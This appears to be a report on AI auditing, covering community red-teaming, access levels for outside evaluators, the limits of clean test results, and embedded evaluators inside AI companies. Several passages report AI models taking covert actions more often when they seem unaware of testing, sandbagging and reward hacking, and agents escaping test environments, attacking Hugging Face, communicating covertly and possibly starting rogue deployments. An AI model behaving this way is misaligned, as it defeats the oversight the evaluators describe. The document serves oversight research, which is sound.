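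These findings are best read as hypotheses, because the participants examined types of system rather than an actual product. They also had technical backgrounds, and the shared worksheet may explain why four groups reached similar conclusions. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that, without a technical audit for comparison, they cannot show that one would have missed these harms. The workshop is still useful preparation for a test. After hearing from the image-removal group, for example, an evaluator would know to request the labelling rules and compare how the software treats drag performers and other people in similar poses.

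### Tools designed with teachers in Hawaiʻi

A ready-made list of harms can leave out what a community cares about most. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 public school teachers on Oʻahu to design their own auditing tools. Hawaiʻi's public schools must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching. Fifteen of the teachers already used AI in their teaching. In four one-hour workshops, the teachers discussed their concerns, looked at AI-generated classroom materials, and sketched tools that would help them find problems.

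One of the samples was a maths puzzle about three children picking pineapples. The answer requires a child to pick 4.8 pineapples, a fault that anyone who solved the puzzle could have found. Most of the teachers objected instead to the choice of pineapples, which are a tourist's idea of Hawaiʻi and recall the plantations that played a part in its colonisation. The teachers also had complaints from their own work. One had noticed ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Maui, and others had seen it leave out a letter that Hawaiian spelling requires.

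The teachers wanted to trace where an answer came from, to see whose perspectives it included or omitted, and to flag problems, partly so that their pupils could practise spotting them. A general-purpose tool might handle the first request by listing citations, but some teachers wanted to know who had taught the source's author. A proverb or story can have several legitimate readings, and these teachers decide whether to trust a reading by asking which teacher it came from. Zhao and colleagues had planned to build a general tool for educators in Hawaiʻi. After the workshops they concluded that it would oversimplify this kind of knowledge, and they published a design for a tool that the community would control.

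The participants rarely talked about changing ChatGPT or competing chatbots. They mostly wanted to decide whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI for lesson planning at all. A teacher can act on such a finding the same day without waiting for the developer, but other users still get the same model.

### Mass public red-teaming

At large public events, by contrast, many strangers attack the same models for a few days. The best known took place in 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 2,000 people, many of them hackers or students, tried to break chatbots made by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They found ways around the safeguards and got the chatbots to give instructions for illegal acts. *Red Teaming Generative AI/NLP, the BB84 quantum cryptography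 protocol* (Radanliev, 2023) said the results were due in February 2024, which would give the companies time to fix what participants had found.

The follow-up event in August 2024 had a clearer standard for what counted as a flaw. Hackers looked for cases in which OLMo, an open language model, fell short of the claims in its documentation. The organisers had deliberately included unachievable claims, and they told the hackers that they would fail to find flaws. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes this taunt as a joke meant to spur them on. The hackers earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

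Companies have replaced the models of 2023, so those results are now mainly of historical interest. Events of this kind bring in far more testers than a workshop can, and a prize attracts people who enjoy breaking things. Those people may not include the dialect speaker or the Hawaiian teacher, whose problems arise during ordinary use.

### Whether volunteers are representative, paid and protected

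Critics can fairly object that none of these groups represents the public. Two of the studies used only students. Deng and colleagues did so to avoid burdening marginalised communities early in the research. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) chose 21 of 32 applicants for workshops on auditing search engines, to balance age, background and motivation. But they had recruited around a university, and 17 of the 21 were under 35.

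An unrepresentative sample can still prove that a failure exists. The dialect speakers' 22 failures would be just as real if every speaker had volunteered. Representativeness matters when someone claims to know how often a failure occurs or to speak for a whole community. Even the 22 teachers disagreed. Some saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, and some had never heard of a traditional bamboo stamp that an AI image misrepresented. Zhao and colleagues would give more weight to people who know the culture well, while letting newcomers learn from them and letting anyone record a disagreement. They also warn against leaving all the work to the community's most marginalised members.

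Users can also miss problems. Rezk and colleagues had participants compare a simple keyword search engine with a more sophisticated one, and showed them some manipulated results. Participants who came to trust the more sophisticated engine examined its results less critically and missed manipulations. Users may therefore be least reliable at spotting problems in the systems they find most convincing, so it would be sensible to add a technical test for planted keywords.

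How to pay testers is harder to settle. Students who used WeAudit tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed. Many who filed few reports relative to their effort wrote especially valuable ones, according to the company reviewers. One reviewer told Deng and colleagues that paying by the report would be unfair to such people, but that paying for exploration would attract others who only pretended to explore. Deng and colleagues argue that companies should pay for this invisible labour because they benefit from it, but the researchers don't propose a formula.

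Payment varied widely across the studies. Rezk and colleagues paid each participant £40 in cash, and Zhao and colleagues gave a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop. Ojewale and colleagues raffled six $50 gift cards, an average of less than $12 per student for two weeks. Paying people for attendance seems fairer than a raffle or a bounty, because those who search carefully and find nothing have also done the work.

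Testers may also have to read or invent distressing material. To check whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm, for example, a tester has to write as someone who wants to hurt themselves. Park and colleagues, three of whom work at eBay, describe a system that could take over some of this writing. An AI agent suggests attacks, flags likely failures and drafts the report, and a person makes the final judgement. In a test with 71 people probing shopping assistants, the agent's help raised the average success rate of attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%.

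This only partly solves the problem of distress, because testers still have to read the chatbot's output, and Park and colleagues designed the system mainly to widen coverage. They also found that people often accepted the agent's verdicts and drafts with little change. If the agent has the same blind spots as the chatbot, users who defer to it will not supply the judgement they were consulted for.

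A simpler protection is to let people choose their tasks. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters on WeAudit's forum had filed only one or two reports, and several preferred discussing findings to searching for them. The report form has a box for marking violent or graphic images, so a site could let its users avoid images marked this way.

### Taking part and having authority

A company can invite users to test its product and then change nothing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like WeAudit leaves the decision to act with the company's staff. Several of the reviewers they interviewed wanted to prioritize reports that had surprised other users, and one explained that surprising images could attract media attention if somebody posted them online. The company would then decide which problems to fix partly out of concern for its reputation. Users have little recourse unless the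 law gives them a way to complain or an institution agrees to hear them, as Amsterdam did when it consulted welfare recipients about a fraud-detection model.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) arranges public involvement on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control at the top. Arnstein called the middle rungs tokenism because participants can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say.

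Even AI evaluators who are free to decide everything still need computers and a model to test. Adan and colleagues address this with a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that the test requires. Access concerns the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, including for how long. Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it describes. Independence has the meaning given earlier and includes the freedom to choose a target without a provider's approval.

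They applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, relying on public documents. The projects fell into three groups.

| Arrangement | Who held authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
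| Dependent innovation | Africans led the design but did not control the resources needed to run tests | 5 | Partial in three; two ran no models |
| Constrained independence | Africans led the design and controlled some or all of the resources | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

A study of software for reading fetal ultrasound scans illustrates extractive collaboration. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and the paper credits ten African co-authors with collecting images, but researchers in Spain designed the study and did all the analysis. They needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware did not keep the African hospitals out of the analysis.

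Masakhane, an African research community, had more control over Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages. It designed the project and published freely, but it tested OpenAI's models with free credits from the company. OpenAI could have ended that access, and several co-authors worked there. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition without depending on any developer, because a foundation grant paid for the computers. A South African team that studied the sentiment of tweets used university machines and volunteers. Adan and colleagues rated only these last two projects high on independence.

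Groups that had authority over a test's design but did not control the resources were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues concede that this is partly a result of how they define independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests. The cases are better evidence that the arrangements were fragile, since all twelve projects ran on temporary resources and none documented a permanent team with its own computers and several years to follow new models.

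To find out whether poverty in Africa alone explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that government AI institutes, mostly from rich countries, ran in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In each test, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next. In February 2025, its institute annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. In July, Kenya wrote its own tasks for the exercise on AI agents described earlier, and Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them under its own rules. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design without being in charge, and Kenya's is the only one the reports don't mention running a model, though it may have done so. The reports don't mention Canada running a model in any of the exercises either,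 so national income can't be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen its role.

The division of labour may still have affected the quality of the results. In the July test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had no documented control over the scorers. No Indian institute took part. This arrangement made the errors harder to correct, though the documents cannot show that it caused them.

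Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead the work on at least one kind of harm, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models for several years. They also recommend letting participants publish separately and keep using the tests they helped to write. The company programmes that the African projects used fall well short of this. They offer credits for a single project or a fixed period, after which researchers must reapply, and none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

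## What access do outside evaluators need, and how much can their tests show?

Anyone with an account can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous answers, but it is much harder to show that it won't. An evaluator who finds nothing may have asked the wrong questions, been blocked by a filter that an attacker could get around, or tested a version that the developer later changed. Deeper access to the model and the company can help rule out some of these explanations. Running more tests also helps, although even after a long series of good results, the true failure rate may be higher than most people expect.

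### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator may want to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's computer network. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that such testing can uncover dangerous abilities before release, while the developer can still act on them. But an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and the results depend on how skilfully the evaluator asks. If the model refuses to help, the evaluator learns only that it refused those particular requests.

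Evaluators can test whether a model is able to help with harmful requests by using a version without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version lacks the refusal training, and a developer may also let the evaluator turn off the classifiers. If this version writes a working attack, only the safeguards keep the public from using that ability. If it tries and fails, the evaluator has some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

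Tests that use only ordinary requests don't bring out everything a model can do. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, may bring out more. For example, an evaluator could train the model on solved hacking exercises and see whether its hacking performance jumps. This gives a better idea of the most a determined user could get from the model. Fine-tuning tests matter particularly when customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or when the developer plans to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

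Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access, which also includes seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use these probabilities to calculate that a particular forbidden reply has, for example, a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing, without asking the question thousands of times.

White-box access lets an evaluator see and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and calculate which of them most affect the answer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes tests that use such information. One looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when the input contains a certain phrase. An evaluator with black-box access would have to guess the phrase. Another test erases a concept such as gender from the model's internal representations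 and checks whether its decisions change.

The evidence for white-box methods comes mainly from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed commercial model. The methods are also still at the research stage, and finding no internal sign of deception doesn't prove that a model isn't deceptive.

Evaluators also need documents and staff interviews, because they can't learn what else a company is running by examining one model, however deeply. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer usually has many versions in use at once, including previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Some of these may be less well controlled than the public version. A company may also protect its public service carefully but leave the weights easy to steal, and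 a thief could then run the model without safeguards. Records of the developer's own tests can reveal that it published only the favourable results, and interviews can reveal that staff don't follow the written procedures.

One kind of access seldom makes up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which would be very hard to find by black-box testing even with the whole training dataset. Similarly, extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't have time to read it.

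### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries with chains of thought; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; classifiers the evaluator can switch off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, the developer's statements about its own tests, and how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
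| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model chooses words, and the classifiers' responses | Technical settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Activations and other internals, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, and direct testing of the classifiers | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and rules on staff access | More than 20 working days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

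The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could already offer AL2, because safeguards such as non-disclosure agreements and remote access would deal with most of the risk.

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a developer's safety and security. The costs are loose estimates.

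| Level | Length and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; mainly black-box access to one system, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
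| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; grey-box access to key systems, extensive documents, interviews and some monitoring | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
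| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. They designed AAL-4 partly for agreements between rival countries, where each side assumes the other might cheat.

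The same number does not mean the same thing on the two scales. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model for six weeks, learn a great deal about it, and still fall far short of AAL-3, which requires examining the whole company.

### What developers have granted

In practice, outside evaluators have usually had much less access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong. No frontier developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 working days.

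In a December 2025 review of the field, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and the few with early access mostly had black-box access. Developers seldom let them test again after an update.

OpenAI and Anthropic, however, gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards and details of how these worked. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also shown METR and Apollo Research its models' reasoning. Both papers relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had better terms than anyone disclosed.

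Access has since improved. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to begin work inside the company, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' main worry is security. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used word probabilities to work out details of a model's internal design, and other research suggesting that white-box access could let someone recover its weights. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, or have a list of the safeguards' weaknesses stolen. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally pass trade secrets from one to another. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report,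 adds that evaluation can expose personal data in sensitive records.

These worries are strongest for white-box access. Evaluators can query or fine-tune a model remotely on the developer's computers, so the weights never leave them. Tlaie and Farrell describe a similar arrangement for deeper tests, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. The technology isn't ready for the largest models. According to Brundage and colleagues, the non-profit OpenMined has tried secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that protect both sides' secrets, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

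Secrecy is a weaker reason for short deadlines, because an evaluator who has already spent a week with the model under a non-disclosure agreement poses little extra risk in the second week. The main obstacles are the cost of supervising outsiders and the launch date. Charnock and colleagues also mention that the developer may change the model so much over 20 working days that the results no longer describe the version it releases.

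Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation works only if both the developer and the evaluator have privacy, because the results are difficult to trust when the evaluator has none. A developer that can see the tests could train its next model to pass them. An evaluator who sends every question through the developer's ordinary service has no technical protection against this.

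A public auditor usually has a stronger claim to information than a private evaluator, but may still not get all of it. Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had committed fraud. The state accused innocent people of fraud and fined them tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found that the state's unemployment agency needed to better explain to people why it had accused them.

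A later audit of the same agency ended in a dispute over data. WKAR (2023), a Michigan public broadcaster, reported that the agency's head accused the auditor of penalising the agency for not providing data it was still working through. In its reply, *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had spent 19 months supplying information and complained that the audit ignored its 2022 reforms.

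Missing data of this kind is hard to interpret because the agency may have been withholding records or may not have had them in order. Either way, the auditor could not calculate, for example, how many fraud findings were wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This seems right for a refusal, but it would be unfair to treat a backlog as evidence of wrongdoing. When there is a backlog, the auditor should say which claims nobody could verify, and people should not rely on those claims until somebody can.

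### What a clean result can show

Evaluators with excellent access still have to decide how much to conclude from finding nothing. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails in 1% of uses has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. After 300 clean trials, evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they can't claim a lower limit. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately this limit for tests of other sizes.

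| Clean trials | Failure rate they support (95% confidence) | Failures that could still occur in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | Below about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

An evaluator who sees one failure needs about 470 trials, instead of 300, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

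Evaluators may not have time to run the larger numbers of trials. If each trial takes an AI agent an hour and the evaluator can run 100 at a time, 30,000 trials will take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. An evaluator with a week of access could not finish, even if every trial worked the first time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If an evaluator asks ten questions 30 times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the 300 trials test only ten cases. Ten cases without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%.

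Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. Suppose an auditor gives the supermarket's hiring tool 300 typed CVs, chosen at random from past applications, and it reads all of them correctly. But one applicant in ten sends a photograph of a handwritten CV, and the test included none of those. The result supports a failure rate below 1% for typed CVs and gives no information about the photographs. If the tool misread every photograph, the overall rate could be as high as:

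(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 10.9%

The auditor could test 30,000 typed CVs and still not know how the tool treats a tenth of the applicants.

Tests that find no failures are weakest as evidence about deliberate misuse, because attackers look for requests that work and keep trying when they fail. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Attackers can also share a successful method. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that defeated its safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The failure rate on randomly chosen requests is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who knows such a method.

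### Why results may not carry over to real use

The simplest problem is that a test may underestimate what the model can do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that results also depend on the prompts and settings used. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, raising the amount of text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. The result is therefore a minimum, and a criminal group with more money might get further. For evaluators to test with larger budgets, the developer or someone else has to pay for the computing.

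A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, run with OpenAI, on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked and counted covert actions, in which it secretly pursued an aim of its own. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Tests that o3 recognised as tests would therefore have made it look better behaved than it was. The researchers could not have run this experiment with black-box access, which does not allow evaluators to edit a model's reasoning.

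A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs in 6.5% of cases that it had recognised a test, but this appeared in its written reasoning in only 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always change their behaviour. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison cases. The result is reassuring, though less so than if the model had not suspected a test.

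A cautious evaluator can count only the trials in which the model seems unaware of the test. If a model passes 300 trials but appears to recognise half of them as tests, the remaining 150 support a failure rate below about 2%. Even that may be optimistic, since the model may have recognised some of the 150 in ways the evaluator can't see.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should get white-box access by default wherever it is reasonable to suspect that a model can recognize a test, and that developers should give outsiders any tools they use themselves to make a model treat a test as real. Apollo is not neutral, since it would benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment supports the practical argument well. Recognition is mostly a concern for tests of how a model chooses to behave, and much less for a test of whether the supermarket's tool can read a handwritten CV.

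*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) connects this to an older problem in economics and public administration. When people have to meet a target, they tend to improve the number without improving what it stands for. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same problem with developers' alignment scores, where it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on those particular tests.

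Developers often change a model's standing instructions, filters or tools after an evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and each conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks can monitor the parts that change daily, a new release can trigger a fresh review, and an auditor might examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. Evaluators also need to know that they tested the version the developer released. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, calls this check "a nontrivial problem".

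Testing can also come too late. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits the companies for the disclosures but observes that no outsider could have discovered or verified what happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

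The last problem is that a test can measure the wrong thing. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what somebody claims about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. For example, a high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems supports a claim about olympiad problems, but does not by itself establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. A model may well have those qualities, but showing that it does requires other evidence.

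The same mistake is easy to make with ordinary products. A hiring tool could agree with a supermarket's past recruiters 95% of the time and still turn away good older applicants, as those recruiters did.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, find that fixed sets of test questions often fail to measure what people use them to measure. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) add that such tests, like companies' internal demonstrations, reveal little about how a system performs in the real world or which groups of people it serves badly. AI agents are even harder to test because they act over long periods and affect their surroundings. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, consider many existing methods unsuitable for them.

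### What evaluators need to report

OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, published in May 2026, deals with many of these problems by asking evaluators to say exactly what they are trying to show. It separates three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different set-up:

- To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user could reasonably have.
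- To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, even if neither performs at its best.
- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could manage with a stated amount of effort.

Evaluators draw wrong conclusions when they confuse ranking models with measuring how dangerous they are. A standard test set-up may be fair for ranking two models but too basic to show how dangerous the better one is.

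The playbook also lists five hazards that can distort a score. In reward hacking, the model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the work. Contamination has a similar effect and occurs when the answers were in the training data or the model can look them up. A model can score too low if it refuses the task or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Finally, some problems may be broken, with a missing file or a wrong answer in the marking scheme.

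These hazards can change a headline result considerably. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could not tell how much it depended on that decision, so OpenAI wants reports to explain such adjustments.

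This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. Those tests suffer most when a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI promises to share guidance on getting the best from its models, and to supply the models' reasoning where evaluators need it to assess deception. The advice sets no minimum for time or for access to a model's internals, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still have only a week.

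Readers therefore need to know what conditions an evaluator worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany each evaluation. It would cover who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would state their reasons, assumptions and limitations for each of these. The card could also include when the results expire, for instance after substantial further training.

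Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how much they disclosed about each subject, from 0 (left out) to 2 (fully covered). The reports averaged 1.25 for what they tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a careful evaluator who left out these details would have scored badly. But without those details, readers can't tell whether an evaluator who found no problems spent a month trying hard to find them or a few days asking simple questions.

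In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask evaluators who work inside companies to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which appeared a few days later, after key companies had committed to opening their operations to outside evaluators, addresses how to make the results useful. When companies announce new access, it is easy to mistake that access for evidence. Even if an evaluator works in a company's offices and can interview anyone, outsiders learn little from a favourable verdict unless they can see what the evaluator tested and how the results support that verdict.

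Cotra thinks evaluation is difficult even before testing begins, because developers seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An evaluator can test, for example, the claim that a model's safeguards will withstand a skilled attacker for 40 hours. But if a developer says only that its model is safe enough to release, the evaluator must first decide what that means, and the developer can always reply that it meant something else.

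## Can evaluators working inside AI companies be independent?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators may read internal records, test unreleased models and talk to the engineers who train them. This access lets them answer questions that testing a finished product can't settle. But they depend on the company to let them in, to show them the right records and, usually, to approve what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and they have kept the promise to different degrees.

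### How evaluators came to work inside the companies

Outside testing used to concentrate on the version of a model that a company was about to release. METR argued in January 2025, in a piece included in its *Updates* list of publications, that such testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. For example, a company's programmers might use a new model for weeks before its release. If the model disabled a monitoring system in that time, an evaluator who later received the finished version might find no trace of it.

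METR began examining internal use in early 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's unedited reasoning. Each also gave METR unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI.

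METR examined whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust against efforts to detect and stop it. It expected that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

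The companies had no right to approve the final report, a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier agreements with assessors. In contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, even the agreement's terms were confidential.

METR was open about the limits of its new arrangement. Any company could withdraw unannounced until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact unpublished information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question.

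In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the danger of internal use became a public concern. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that agents OpenAI had supposedly isolated had been communicating on a message board. Apollo Research argued that testing the finished model would have come too late to catch the attack. The group also wants outsiders to examine training, judging by the title of an essay on its *Scheming research* page, "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments".

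### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and then attacks it. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

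Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access on September 12. Both companies also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a looser promise, because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it an employee's access. OpenAI presented the programme it announced in November as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may well be true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge and suspects that the company is retreating from it.

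### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms, including the kinds of information Anthropic may remove.

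OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms for the others.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
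|---|---|---|
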